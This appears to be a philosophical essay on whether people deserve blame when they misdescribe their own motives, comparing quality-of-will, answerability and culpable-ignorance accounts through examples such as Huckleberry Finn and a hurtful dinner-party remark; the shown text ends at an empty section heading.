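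In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) describes good will as responsiveness to moral reasons, the considerations that in fact make an act right. Ill will is responsiveness to sinister reasons, such as the fact that an act would make someone suffer. In one of her examples, Jeanne is very rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If Jeanne comes from a place where people say "shut up" all the time and has never met anyone who minded, she hurt him by accident. If she is venting after a long day, she is blameworthy, because the likelihood of hurting Joseph should have stopped her. If she enjoys hurting people, she is even more blameworthy. But Arpaly does not think ill will is always worse than indifference. She considers someone who coolly kills for profit much worse than someone who likes to unnerve their employees.

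Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder later explained the will in terms of desire. According to a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. People have good will if they intrinsically desire the right ends, conceived in the right way. Their definition of blameworthiness, quoted on the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018), covers wrong acts done from an intrinsic desire for something bad or from "indifference to the lure of the right or good".

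This definition does not require speakers to know about their cruelty, because people can fail to notice what they want. It also doesn't require them to be willing to defend it, as Doris's theory of values does. A speaker who acts on a wish to see a friend wince acts from ill will even if they would be ashamed of the wish, though the shame might affect how much blame they deserve. In the earlier *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) proposed that praise and blame depend on how deep the attitudes behind an act are and how little they conflict with the person's other deep attitudes. By that standard, someone who is otherwise deeply kind deserves less blame for acting on a cruel impulse than a bully does.

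McKenna (2019), in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, understands quality of will as regard for other people's interests and for moral considerations. He compares responsibility to a conversation. An act's meaning depends on the quality of will behind it, blame is a reply, and the person blamed can answer with an apology, an excuse or a defiant dismissal. In his example, Daphne hears Leslie make what she takes to be a racist remark about Hispanics, so she leaves Leslie out of a lunch with a Hispanic friend of theirs. If Daphne has misunderstood the remark, her coldness is like a reply that misses the point.

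This comparison makes the agent's understanding more important than it is for Arpaly. Russell (2017) explains in *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*, a review of McKenna's earlier book, that a responsible agent must be able to appreciate the quality of will with which she acts, much as a competent speaker must understand how others will take her words. If a general ability is enough, the dinner-party speaker probably has it. If the speaker must have been able to recognize this particular cruelty, someone who couldn't would escape blame on McKenna's view but not on Arpaly's. The comparison with language favors requiring only the general ability, because a fluent speaker can misjudge how one sentence will sound.

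### Huckleberry Finn

In Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. He feels guilty toward Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. He tries to think of an excuse for not turning Jim in, but can't, and decides to turn him in. But when he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he finds that he can't do it. He tells them that the man on his raft is white, and tricks them into thinking there is smallpox aboard. Afterward, he concludes that he is too weak to do the right thing and might as well stop trying.

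Huck thus explains his conduct as a failure of nerve, but Arpaly proposes a different explanation. On the raft, Huck keeps noticing that Jim talks like him and shares his knowledge, ignorance and superstitions. He never consciously reflects on these impressions, but they lead him to treat Jim more and more as a friend. At one point he surprises himself by apologizing to Jim, something unthinkable in a society that treats Black men as less than human. By the time he has a chance to betray Jim, he is reluctant to do it because he has come to see him as a person.

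If this is what happened, the argument that Huck deserves credit is short:

1. Jim's humanity makes it right to help him.
2. Huck helps Jim because he perceives Jim's humanity.
3. People deserve praise for doing the right thing in response to what makes it right.
4. Therefore, Huck deserves praise.

Huck would reject the first premise, since he thinks he is doing wrong, and the second would not occur to him. But both could still be true, and the third premise does not require him to understand his own motive. If his perception of Jim moved him, he can deserve credit for it even if he calls it weakness.

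Arpaly describes a less dramatic case in a later paper, also titled *Moral Worth*. Ted says he may not be "a moral guy", because he drinks, gambles and doesn't mind that his brother is gay. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he buys her a drink to help her relax and talk, although he believes that drinking is immoral. Unlike Huck, Ted can correctly say that concern for his friend moved him, but he fails to recognize this concern as a moral reason for buying the drink. A person can therefore act for a good reason without recognizing it as good, whether or not they know that it moved them.

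The same reasoning supports blame for hidden bad motives. If it is wrong to humiliate a friend for pleasure, and a wish to do so moved the speaker at dinner, then the speaker acted from ill will. The speaker's belief that they were being honest does not change their motive, just as Huck's belief that he was being weak does not change his.

If Arpaly's later paper is right, anyone who praises Huck cannot excuse the speaker just because the speaker thought the remark was right. Eve does not deserve blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly believes to be vitamins, or praise if she gives him vitamins that she believes to be poison. Arpaly argues that moral ignorance, if it excuses people at all, should work in the same way. So if sincerely believing that an act is right cancels blame, sincerely believing that it is wrong cancels credit, including Huck's.

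One possible excuse is that the speaker did not know what made the remark wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Talbert and Elizabeth Harman hold that blame requires awareness of the features that make an act wrong, but not the belief that it is wrong. On this view, a man in the ancient world who beat his slave could be blameworthy even if he had never questioned slavery, because he knew he was hurting someone. Arpaly does not require even this awareness. If the speaker's cruelty was the only thing that made the remark wrong, and the speaker was unaware of it, Talbert and Harman apparently have to excuse the speaker, but Arpaly does not.

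### Acting for a reason or merely in line with it

A critic could object that Huck's behavior merely happened to fit a moral reason. Arpaly accepts that this is possible. If Huck spared Jim because of a primitive instinct, like the one that makes people favor animals with big eyes, she says he did not act for a reason and deserves no praise. She thinks Jonathan Bennett, who wrote a well-known 1974 paper on Huck, saw him as merely softhearted, a racist boy who does something good by accident. But *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) presents Bennett as one of Huck's admirers.

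Arpaly explains what makes a good deed accidental with Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Even if honesty were always profitable, and the grocer therefore reliably fair, his fairness would still be accidental in the sense that matters, because he charges fair prices for the profit, and profit isn't what makes them fair. Similarly, someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal ends up with a great novel by accident. Huck therefore deserves credit only if he was reluctant to turn Jim in because Jim is a person.

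That reason must also have produced the act in the right way. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, as Hatcher describes it, whether someone acts on the basis of something depends on what causes the act, and the causation must not be "deviant". Suppose the speaker at dinner notices their own wish to hurt the friend, and noticing it flusters them so much that the word "dull" slips out. Their ill will caused the remark, but they did not make it in order to hurt anyone. The friend could reasonably dislike the wish but could not blame the speaker for acting on it.

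People who act for a good reason may still deserve little credit if they do not care much about it. Arpaly discusses Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who sometimes felt compassion for the regime's victims but called it weakness and easily overcame it. Suppose that one evening he was too tired to resist this compassion and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Arpaly thinks he would deserve hardly any praise, even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, because his compassion was so shallow that he acted on it only when tired. Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to overcome his convictions without fatigue.

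Readers of the novel can dispute Arpaly's interpretation of Huck. In the final chapters, he goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate and pointless plan for freeing Jim, which keeps Jim locked up much longer than necessary. That is hard to reconcile with deep concern for Jim. But Arpaly's argument does not depend on her interpretation. She says people who interpret Huck differently can still agree that he would deserve credit if he had the motives she describes.

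Other philosophers think even those motives would not be enough. Sliwa (2016) argues in *Moral worth and moral knowledge* that an act has moral worth only if it comes from both a concern for doing what is right and the knowledge that the act is right. Huck doesn't know that helping Jim is right. James Montmarquet also denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck lacks the relevant moral belief. Michael Zimmerman considers Huck blameworthy, because Huck did what he believed to be wrong.

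Arpaly argues that moral concern is not enough to make someone praiseworthy. She imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks it is wrong to kill Jews but not other people. Ron would like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He deserves no praise, since her being Jewish has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her. The case does not refute Sliwa, who could reply that Ron's belief that killing Tamara would be wrong rests on too bad a reason to count as knowledge.

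Arpaly's better evidence is an example from ordinary life, a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates. Most people who knew him would probably think he was a kind person who was bad at moral theory. If Sliwa's condition is correct, he deserves no moral credit for helping them unless he knows that helping is right. That seems too harsh, because he helped because his classmates needed it, whatever he thought about morality.

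### When something other than the will tips the decision

The voter in Doris's example is harder to blame on this view. If she chose a candidate because of where the candidate's name appeared on the ballot, her choice does not express ill will toward anyone. The influence of the name's position resembles the instinct that might have led Huck to save Jim, for which he would deserve no credit. She may also have cared a great deal about the homeless shelter but mistakenly thought that both candidates would do equal harm to homeless people. If her mistake was not due to indifference, there is no ill will or indifference to blame her for.

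Perhaps people show indifference by being careless about what influences them. Arpaly points out that we tend to notice things we care about. A bird lover is more likely than other people to see a bird on the roof, and someone who cares about morality is more likely to realize that a joke might offend. Failing to notice an influence on one's decisions could therefore be a sign of caring too little about the people those decisions affect.

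The tired parole judge is a useful test because so much is at stake for the prisoner. Suppose a judge has read that fatigue may make judges refuse parole more often, but hears ten cases without a break to get home early. Fatigue is not a bad motive, but the judge has knowingly put other people's freedom at risk, and a prisoner could fairly call that indifference.

Arpaly holds that the more moral concern it would take to do the right thing, the less blame people deserve for failing to do it. This is why we make allowances for someone who is uncharitable while grieving. A judge who has never heard of the effect would need extraordinary concern to search for it, so not searching shows hardly any indifference.

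Many people fall between these two judges. They know irrelevant things can sway a decision, but assume they themselves are exceptions. This could be an honest mistake, and how they respond to evidence may help show whether it is. If a judge sees that most of his refusals come just before lunch and doesn't care, he is indifferent to the prisoners. If he is alarmed and changes his schedule, his earlier confidence was more likely a mistake about himself.

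A bad result alone doesn't show that someone was indifferent. Philosophers have debated this in connection with forgetting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Angela Smith's view that forgetting a friend's birthday can reveal too little concern for the friend. Levy and Talbert think people often see a lack of concern in unwitting wrongdoers only because the consequences were bad, though Murray and colleagues have published evidence against this explanation. People may be tempted to make the same inference when a hidden influence affects a decision. A judge's refusal to release a prisoner doesn't by itself establish that the judge didn't care, even if the prisoner feels sure of it. Carelessness about an influence is good evidence of indifference only if the person had some warning and could have done something about the influence without extraordinary effort.

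### Deserved blame that is seldom warranted

The main drawback of quality-of-will views is that people may deserve blame that others have no good grounds for giving them. On these views, a person deserves blame if they really acted from ill will or indifference. Blame is warranted, in the sense used here, only if the person blaming them has good enough evidence that they did. Arpaly uses "warranted" to mean deserved, but she distinguishes what people deserve from whether anyone should blame them.

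These can easily differ when people misdescribe their motives. The friend cannot observe the speaker's cruelty, and the speaker sincerely reports being motivated by honesty. Gideon Rosen raised a similar problem for the view that blame must ultimately rest on someone knowingly acting against their better judgment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks such episodes are very hard to identify because minds are opaque, even to their owners. Arpaly's account of indifference faces the same difficulty. She admits that it can be hard to tell whether a spouse doesn't see the dust on the floor or doesn't care about it.

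Other people sometimes have better evidence about an agent's motives than the agent does. Jim calls Huck the best friend he has ever had as Huck paddles away intending to betray him. Jim is wrong about Huck's plans, but he has spent a long time with Huck and may understand his feelings better than Huck does. An old friend of the speaker might be in a similar position.

In McKenna's conversational model of responsibility, the person blamed gets a chance to correct misunderstandings. But if they sincerely misdescribe their own motives, they may create a misunderstanding or think a correct accusation is unfair.

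The problem is less serious when the friend can make a smaller complaint. Joseph may be unable to tell whether Jeanne was venting or enjoying his pain. But if he knows that she understood how rude she was being, he can see that she cared too little about his feelings either way. He has good grounds for resenting that, though not for the additional blame that cruelty would deserve. Similarly, if honesty did not justify humiliating the friend in front of other guests, the friend can resent the speaker's lack of consideration without knowing about the cruelty. But if the remark would have been acceptable coming from an honest person, the friend has no smaller complaint, and whether there is any complaint at all depends on a motive that neither of them can see well.

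Doris concludes from such uncertainty that blaming people risks wronging them. Defenders of quality-of-will views can agree and still hold that people deserve blame. If the friend accuses the speaker of cruelty on a hunch and happens to be right, the speaker deserves the blame, but the friend has still treated them unfairly. A jury likewise treats a guilty person unfairly when it convicts them without enough evidence.

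McKenna thinks that others have a reason to blame someone who deserves it, but that other considerations can outweigh this reason. He also points out that openly blaming people can harm their social lives, personal freedom and emotional stability. Russell objects that McKenna does not separate justified blame clearly enough from justified ways of expressing it. This distinction is useful here because the friend may have enough evidence to feel hurt and be wary of the speaker, but not enough to denounce them in front of everyone they know.

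The speaker's mistake also makes it harder to repair the friendship. Strawson says that asking for forgiveness partly involves admitting that one showed an attitude others could properly resent, and renouncing that attitude. A speaker who sees only honesty in the remark can apologize for being blunt, but cannot renounce cruelty they don't believe they showed.

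## Answerability views

On answerability views, a person's being responsible for an act or attitude means that others can properly ask them to justify it. For example, someone who minds a remark will often ask the speaker why they made it. Others can properly ask because the act or attitude embodies a judgment about reasons.

These views draw on T. M. Scanlon's work. His Oxford lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, set out to explain responsibility within a contractualist account of morality, on which an act is right if it fits principles that nobody with suitable motives could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. If morality concerns what people can justify to one another, it is natural to tie responsibility to justification too. In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon argued that people are responsible for their judgment-sensitive attitudes. These attitudes,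 which include beliefs but not headaches, change in a rational person when that person's judgment about their justification changes.

Angela Smith took much of her inspiration from that book. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, she holds that people are responsible for whatever has a rational connection to their evaluative judgments. That includes most of their beliefs, desires and emotions, as well as what they tend to notice and many things they unintentionally leave undone. It does not include their height, which they can be asked to explain but not to justify. Her *Deep Responsibility* extends the account beyond morality, so the friend at the dinner party is answerable for the plot of the dull novel in the same sense that the speaker is answerable for the remark. People are open to moral criticism only if what they are answerable for violates a moral norm.

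Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, explains answerability as the result of settling a question. She adapts G. E. M. Anscombe's idea, from the 1957 book *Intention*, that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Anyone who intentionally leaves a conference early has settled the question of whether to leave, so it makes sense to ask which considerations, if any, they treated as settling it. "No particular reason" is an acceptable reply, just as "none" is when someone asks how much money is in your pocket. The question fails to apply only when it rests on a false assumption, such as that you have a pocket. By settling questions, people reveal what they find true, valuable or worth doing, and Hieronymi thinks that resentment and gratitude are responses to what is revealed.

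Smith identifies responsibility with answerability. Hieronymi thinks that anyone who is answerable is responsible, but she leaves room for responsibility without answerability. For example, a creature might have a view of what matters and show others ill will, yet be unable to think about its own reasons and so fail to understand a request for them. According to Smith, Scanlon later backed away from the idea that moral criticism implicitly demands a justification.

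### What the view asks of an answer

Whether others can properly ask a person to answer for an action is a separate question from whether the person can reply, replies truly about their motive, or offers a good justification. The word "answerable" can obscure this difference because it suggests that a responsible person must have an answer, and perhaps a true one.

In these philosophers' sense, whether others can properly ask depends on the person being asked. A stranger at the next table may have no business questioning the speaker about the remark, but the speaker is still answerable for it. The speaker also need not be able to reply. Hieronymi points out that people can be answerable to someone whose language they do not speak. Smith adds that they need not remember their reasons or have consciously reflected on them, as long as they had reasons that others can reasonably expect them to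 defend.

On Hieronymi's and Smith's views, responsibility requires only that others can properly ask a person for their reasons. Whether the answer is true, or a good justification, affects what others should think of the person afterward. Someone who makes a hurtful remark to a friend might truthfully admit to wanting to see the friend wince, which doesn't justify the remark. If they instead say that friends deserve the truth, that may be a good justification but not the reason they made the remark. Hieronymi allows for such mistakes when she notes that someone who explains why they left a conference may be sincere but wrong.

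Being able to give reasons for a choice does not prove that a person is answerable for it. Participants in the photograph experiment explained choices they had not made, so the reasons they gave were not their reasons for any actual choice. The people who defended reversed moral opinions are a harder case, because someone who argues for surveillance may be forming that view as they speak, and others could then ask them to justify it.

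The friend can still assess a confabulator's answer as a defense of the remark, and ask whether honesty really justified humiliating someone in front of other guests. The answer also shows which considerations the speaker is willing to endorse. But it does not defend the judgment that the remark expressed, something like "my friend's pain is a reason to say this". Smith describes a person who consciously believes in racial equality but finds herself treating someone's race as a reason not to trust her. What she sincerely says she believes does not settle what she treats as a reason, so Smith thinks it makes sense to ask her to justify her reaction.

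Smith's view assumes that unreflective reactions embody judgments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often construct justifications for their moral attitudes after forming them. Smith replies that Haidt is denying a role only to conscious, effortful reasoning, and that quick intuitions may still contain evaluations. She does not think any experiment has yet settled whether they do.

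Answerability views risk stretching "judgment" to cover any desire that moves a person. Smith avoids this by excluding genuine phobias, though she says that explaining why would take a fuller discussion. One possible test is whether the reaction changes with the person's beliefs about the facts. If the speaker would have lost all wish to hurt the friend on learning that the friend was ill, the wish behaves like a judgment about what the friend deserves. A phobic fear of spiders, by contrast, persists after the person learns that the spider is harmless.

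On Hieronymi's view, the voter is answerable for her vote because she settled the question of whom to vote for. Others could ask her to justify it even if she had picked a name for no reason.

Hieronymi also denies that people must be able to examine and correct an attitude to be responsible for it. Self-knowledge helps people manage their attitudes, but an attitude can show disregard for others whether or not its owner could have managed it. She imagines a chauvinist who lives where such attitudes are common and nobody has ever questioned his. Paying attention and trying harder would not have made him behave better, yet she thinks the people he slights can resent him. She compares this with distrusting someone who cannot become more reliable, which is not unfair to that person.

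If Hieronymi is right, a speaker who could not have recognized their own cruelty is still answerable for it. This conflicts with Todd and Tognazzini's requirement that people be able to recognize the actual reason against what they do. The comparison with distrust does not settle which view is right, because distrust is mainly an expectation about what someone will do, whereas to resent someone is to accuse them of a wrong.

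### The mother of a murderer

Shoemaker thinks that answerability views overlook people who are responsible for attitudes they have no reasons for. He describes a mother who judges her serial-killer son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her care reflects on her because it is one of her deepest commitments, but it does not rest on reasons, so she has none to give. Shoemaker regards a demand for justification as a form of communication, which depends on what the other person is capable of. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, quotes him as writing that a demand to justify such a groundless commitment would be "without a point as a demand". On Shoemaker's account, the mother's care is attributable to her, but she is not answerable for it.

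Smith doubts that the mother lacks reasons. A woman who gave her son up for adoption at birth, or who never received any kindness from him, would probably not feel the same way. The mother's care responds to years of shared life, and she could cite those years if asked. Smith admits that this reply is unsatisfying, because she sees no way to settle the disagreement. The reply is also incomplete, because an attachment can depend on a shared history without embodying any judgment about it, as a dog's attachment to its owner presumably does.

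Smith's stronger objection is that Shoemaker's account makes people responsible for too much. If they are responsible for whatever psychological features explain their motives and attitudes, they are responsible for obsessive-compulsive disorder, Tourette syndrome and severe depression. Smith imagines someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting a badly injured friend in the hospital, then takes it back on learning that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. She concludes that people who use words like "coward" already assume that the person they are describing is answerable. Shoemaker could reply that Joe's disorder is not part of his deep self in the way that a mother's love for her son is part of hers. But he would have to explain the difference without appealing to what the mother judges or endorses, since she judges her son to be worthless.

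Smith also denies that accountability is a separate kind of responsibility. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife, Martha, carnations every anniversary despite years of hints about what she would like, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable for the flowers and accountable for the affairs. Smith imagines that Martha instead loses patience over the flowers and confronts him resentfully. George has done nothing different, so it would be strange if he now bore a different kind of responsibility. Smith thinks the affairs differ only in being a more serious failing.

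In cases of misdescribed motives, the dispute matters most if the speaker's cruelty rests on no judgment. Shoemaker could then say that the remark shows the speaker to be cruel, but that there is no point in asking them to justify the cruelty. Smith would have to insist that there was a judgment after all, or accept that the speaker is not responsible for the cruelty, which is part of what the friend minds.

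### "Why?" with no answer and with a false one

Hubbs defends Smith by distinguishing two purposes of asking "Why?". The questioner may want to know what the person saw in doing something, or may be demanding that the person either defend what they did or disavow it. Anscombe noticed that the question can be appropriate even when "the answer is that there is no answer". A petty thief may say that he stole something because he just felt like it. He cannot justify the theft, but he accepts the question. He can also disavow the theft by admitting that it was wrong, which is all that disavowing a past act can amount to.

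The mother can do something similar. She may be unable to stop caring about her son, but she can admit that her care is unjustified, which uses a communicative ability that Shoemaker seems to think she lacks. Someone could object that the thief might have acted differently if he had thought about his reasons, but thinking would not change the mother's feelings. Hubbs replies that this objection makes rational control the real condition of responsibility, which begs the question against Scanlon and Smith, who want to explain responsibility for attitudes that people do not seem to control. The reply seems fair, although it is odd to demand that the mother disavow her care when she had already done so before anyone asked.

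Unlike the thief and the mother, confabulators do not know what they cannot justify, and they have an answer ready. For someone who wants information, a false answer is worse than none, because it tends to end the inquiry. But the demand to defend or disavow the dinner-party remark still applies to the speaker, who knew that they were calling the novel dull in front of other people and that it would hurt. When the friend asks why, the speaker accepts the question and tries to answer it. If people remain answerable when they have no answer, they should also remain answerable when they give a false one.

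Hubbs's reply is harder to extend to the cruelty itself. Anscombe thought that people can reject the question "Why are you doing X?" if they did not know they were doing X. In her example, a man pumps water into a house without knowing that someone has poisoned the water. It makes sense to ask him why he is pumping, but not why he is poisoning the household. If the friend asks, "Why did you humiliate me for fun?", the speaker will sincerely deny having done so, and will seem to be in the same position as the man at the pump.

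However, the man at the pump was ignorant of a fact about the water, and nothing in his mind favored poisoning anyone, whereas the speaker is unaware of a wish in their own mind to hurt the friend, which influenced them. Hieronymi thinks that not knowing what one was doing keeps the question from applying, but only if we set aside the possibility of unconscious decisions. If the speaker decided, without realizing it, that the friend's pain was worth causing, the question can apply to that decision. Smith's account leads to the same conclusion, since she does not require people to be aware of their reasons. Hubbs's argument does not establish this on its own, because the agents in his examples accept that the question applies.

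The speaker does not believe they were being cruel, so they cannot disavow the cruelty as the thief disavows the theft. But they can disavow it conditionally, by saying that if they made the remark to hurt the friend, there was no excuse for it. This concedes the moral point and leaves only the factual question of why they made the remark, which the friend may be better able to answer. A speaker who refuses to say even this, and insists that the friend would have deserved to be hurt, gives the friend good evidence of ill will.

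### Answering to standards

These difficulties arise partly because the question is a request for reasons. O'Brien (2021), in *Answerability Without Reasons*, argues that the most basic kind of answerability concerns practical standards, the requirements people must meet to do what they intend. Suppose Sorin says that he is taking the number 78 bus to town, then starts to board the 550. His companion Sada asks, "Don't you need to get on the 78?" She is pointing out that he is failing to do what he set out to do, not asking him to weigh the reasons for going to town.

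According to O'Brien, people weigh reasons against each other before deciding, but standards apply once they have decided. Someone making tea does not weigh boiling the water against scalding the pot, because making tea properly involves both. She argues that knowing how to do something includes knowing its standards, and that people who act intentionally can usually draw on this knowledge. That would explain why they can readily answer questions about what they are doing.

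O'Brien accepts that people sometimes answer for their reasons too. In one of her examples, Sally is typing a syllabus late at night, and a friend asks whether sleep isn't more important. Sally may reply that it would be too embarrassing to turn up without a syllabus. But O'Brien denies that answerability fundamentally depends on reasons, because people also have to answer for whether they are doing something properly.

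This helps with misdescribed motives because people usually know what they are doing better than they know why. The stocking shoppers knew they were choosing a pair as the best, whatever made it seem so. The friend at dinner could take the speaker at their word and object that, by the standards of honest criticism, someone trying to help a novelist should have mentioned which chapters dragged and waited until the other guests had gone home. The friend can make this complaint without settling what the speaker's motive was.

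But O'Brien explicitly denies that this basic answerability is a kind of moral responsibility. A person can meet all the standards of a cruel joke. The standards also depend on the person's intention, so getting the intention wrong means getting the standards wrong too. If the speaker's real aim was to wound, a blunt verdict in front of an audience succeeded, and treating it as clumsy criticism gives the speaker too much credit.

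### What asking achieves

Even when a demand for reasons is proper, it may do little good. In *How Can We Answer for Answerability?*, Tierney discusses Jenny McCarthy, an American celebrity who campaigns against vaccines. Interviewers repeatedly asked her to justify her claims about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. She did not change her mind, and the interviews arguably brought her views to a larger audience. Tierney also cites a 2013 study by Fernbach and colleagues, in which listing reasons for supporting a political policy did not moderate people's views. Explaining how the policy would work did moderate them, and it also made people less likely to donate to organizations on their side.

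This worry doesn't refute Smith's view, because she claims only that a demand for justification would make sense, not that it would persuade anyone. McCarthy can be answerable for her claims even if no interviewer should have given her a platform. But if people are often just as confident after being asked for reasons, that is a good argument for asking differently.

It is unclear how well Fernbach's method would work on confabulators, because his participants explained policies rather than their own minds. Asking the dinner-party speaker how the remark came about might produce a second confabulation. The question would help only if it led the speaker to notice that they do not know the answer.

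A false answer can also be valuable as a commitment, as Doris's account of conversation suggests. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, argue that when people attribute beliefs or preferences to themselves, they are then expected to live up to those attributions. They imagine a version of the stocking experiment in which the pairs really differ. One shopper's choice depends on position, but she attributes it to the knitting pattern. She then buys only stockings with that pattern and recommends them to her friends. Strijbos and de Bruin think she has earned the authority to say that she prefers the pattern, even though she was wrong about why she made her first choice.

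Sincerity alone does not earn this authority. In another example from Strijbos and de Bruin, a parent repeatedly concludes that time with the children matters more than a promotion, but keeps working late. Eventually, the parent's spouse stops listening to these declarations and wants to see a change in behavior. Strijbos and de Bruin follow Victoria McGeer in thinking that people must regulate themselves so that what they say about themselves comes true. This includes taking precautions against influences they cannot detect by thinking about their reasons.

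Strijbos and de Bruin do not claim that only the future matters. The shopper's later purchases make it true that she prefers the pattern, but they cannot make it true that the pattern caused her original choice. A speaker who claims that friends deserve the truth should be willing to tell it even when doing so is to the speaker's disadvantage, and to hear it about their own work. If the speaker praises an employer's equally dull novel the following week, the speaker has failed to act on that answer, and the friend has a new reason to doubt it.

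The content of a commitment matters as much as whether the person keeps it. The shopper does no harm by living up to her mistaken description of her motives. But a speaker who resolves to be the honest one among their friends may keep delivering blunt verdicts at dinner, still wanting to see people wince, and now justify them as honesty. The friend would be better off if the speaker made the conditional disavowal, because it commits the speaker to not treating a friend's pain as a reason to speak.

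## Blame for the false explanation itself

If a speaker keeps humiliating a friend and calling it honesty, the friend has reason to resent the explanation as well as the cruelty of the remarks. Because of the explanation, a friend who saw the speaker smile must either doubt what they saw or accuse the speaker of lying.

A liar is easy to blame for a false explanation because a liar knows that it is false. Ignorance usually excuses, so whether the friend can blame a speaker who believes the explanation depends largely on whether the speaker is to blame for not knowing that it is false.

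### Looking for an earlier fault

On the usual view, ignorance is culpable when it results from a person's own earlier fault. John, who mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch, may lose his excuse if he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread. Holly Smith calls such an earlier fault a benighting act, an act or omission that leaves someone without a true belief that their later act is wrong. Blame for the later act is then derivative, because it depends on the earlier fault, as it does when someone acts wrongly after getting drunk voluntarily.

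Nobody is given an account of their own motives. The stocking shoppers could not have noticed the effect of position however carefully they examined their thoughts, and nothing they had done earlier was to blame for that. Blame for the dinner-party speaker's false explanation can more plausibly be traced to earlier conduct if friends complained for years and the speaker laughed it off.

Even then, the speaker may have had no idea that laughing it off was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument, originally Michael Zimmerman's, that if ignorance excuses, the speaker is to blame for ignoring the complaints only if they knew at the time that they shouldn't, or were to blame for not knowing. The same condition applies to whatever led to their ignorance, so the blame must trace back to something they did while believing that it was wrong all things considered. Many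 people who misread their motives probably never did such a thing, and it would be hard to identify if they had. Zimmerman accepts that people deserve blame much less often than we suppose.

Manuel Vargas raises another difficulty in "The Trouble with Tracing". He argues that in many cases that seem suited to tracing, the person did not know enough at the earlier time either. Suppose the speaker decided at fifteen to stop taking other people's hurt feelings so seriously. A fifteen-year-old can hardly foresee mistaking cruelty for candor at forty. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, offers two strategies for answering Vargas and concludes that tracing is much less problematic than Vargas thought. Some philosophers, including Fischer and Tognazzini, require only that the person could foresee the general kind of harm. A teenager can foresee that someone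 who ignores hurt feelings will end up hurting people. But that is a better reason to blame the adult for the remarks than for misunderstanding them.

Other philosophers do not require a knowing fault. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts Zimmerman's kind of view with attributionism, which holds people culpable whenever their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, thinks requiring a knowing fault assumes too narrow an idea of control, and appeals to people's capacities instead. William FitzPatrick appeals to vices such as arrogance, laziness and incuriosity. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his aggressive methods are permissible. FitzPatrick blames Potter for his ignorance if those vices produced it and he could reasonably have been expected to do better, given his abilities and opportunities.

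Levy objects that Potter does not see his attitudes as vices, so from his own point of view he has no reason to change them. A speaker who is certain of their own honesty differs from Potter if they believe, as most people do, that others often misjudge their own motives. That belief already gives them a reason, from their own point of view, to be less certain.

Blaming the speaker may not require finding an earlier fault. James Montmarquet argues that people directly control how carefully they form their beliefs. Zimmerman replies that taking care is an action, whereas the resulting belief is a state. That dispute matters less here, because giving an explanation is itself an action, and the speaker could have said, "I'm not sure why I said that." Someone who claims more certainty than they have grounds for is careless at the moment of speaking, whatever their history. This carelessness hardly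 matters in a survey about stockings, but it matters a good deal when a friend will rely on the answer to decide whether to trust the speaker again.

### Preferring not to know

Some people don't know their motives because they would rather not know them. Michele Moody-Adams calls ignorance affected when it involves "a choice not to know something that is morally important" and that the person could easily have known (quoted in Benson's reply to her, *Culture and Responsibility*). She was writing about people who take part in wrongs that their culture accepts, such as ancient slavery, and she calls affected ignorance the main obstacle to moral progress in social practices (quoted in Wieland 2017).

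People can begin to avoid a fact before they know it. *You Oughta Know*, a paper on whether knowledge can be morally mandatory, describes Erica, who loves her designer heels and avoids information about the sweatshop that made them. She fears her conscience would revolt, so she must already suspect something. The dinner-party speaker might likewise have a faint sense of having enjoyed the friend's face falling, and avoid thinking about the evening again. Blame for the false explanation could then be traced to this avoidance, because the speaker knew there was a question and chose to leave it alone.

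Moody-Adams's definition does not cover hidden influences like ballot order, since even a voter who was willing to know about it would not detect it. Having a motive for ignorance also does not prove that anyone chose it. Benson points out that Aristotle, a privileged free man, had every incentive not to examine slavery. He examined it anyway and concluded that some kinds were natural. Similarly, a person might think hard and sincerely about why they hurt a friend and still reach a flattering, false conclusion.

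Benson thinks the practical question is whether others can fairly expect someone to know, and this expectation may be unfair even if the person could, strictly speaking, find out. He also warns that people who use the idea of affected ignorance can become smug about what others ought to have known. This warning applies especially to motives, because it is easy to tell someone that they knew their real motive deep down.

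Freedman argues in *Knowing Better* that people can be culpable for motivated ignorance they did not will. She focuses on people who benefit from their social position at others' expense, and holds that they should know better as long as the facts are ordinarily and easily knowable. Suppose a husband believes he leaves the housework to his wife because she is particular about how it is done, when really he dislikes doing it. He may never have chosen to be ignorant of his motive. But he benefits from a mistake that leaves her with the housework, and he could learn a lot by asking her whether she minds.

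### An obligation to know one's reasons

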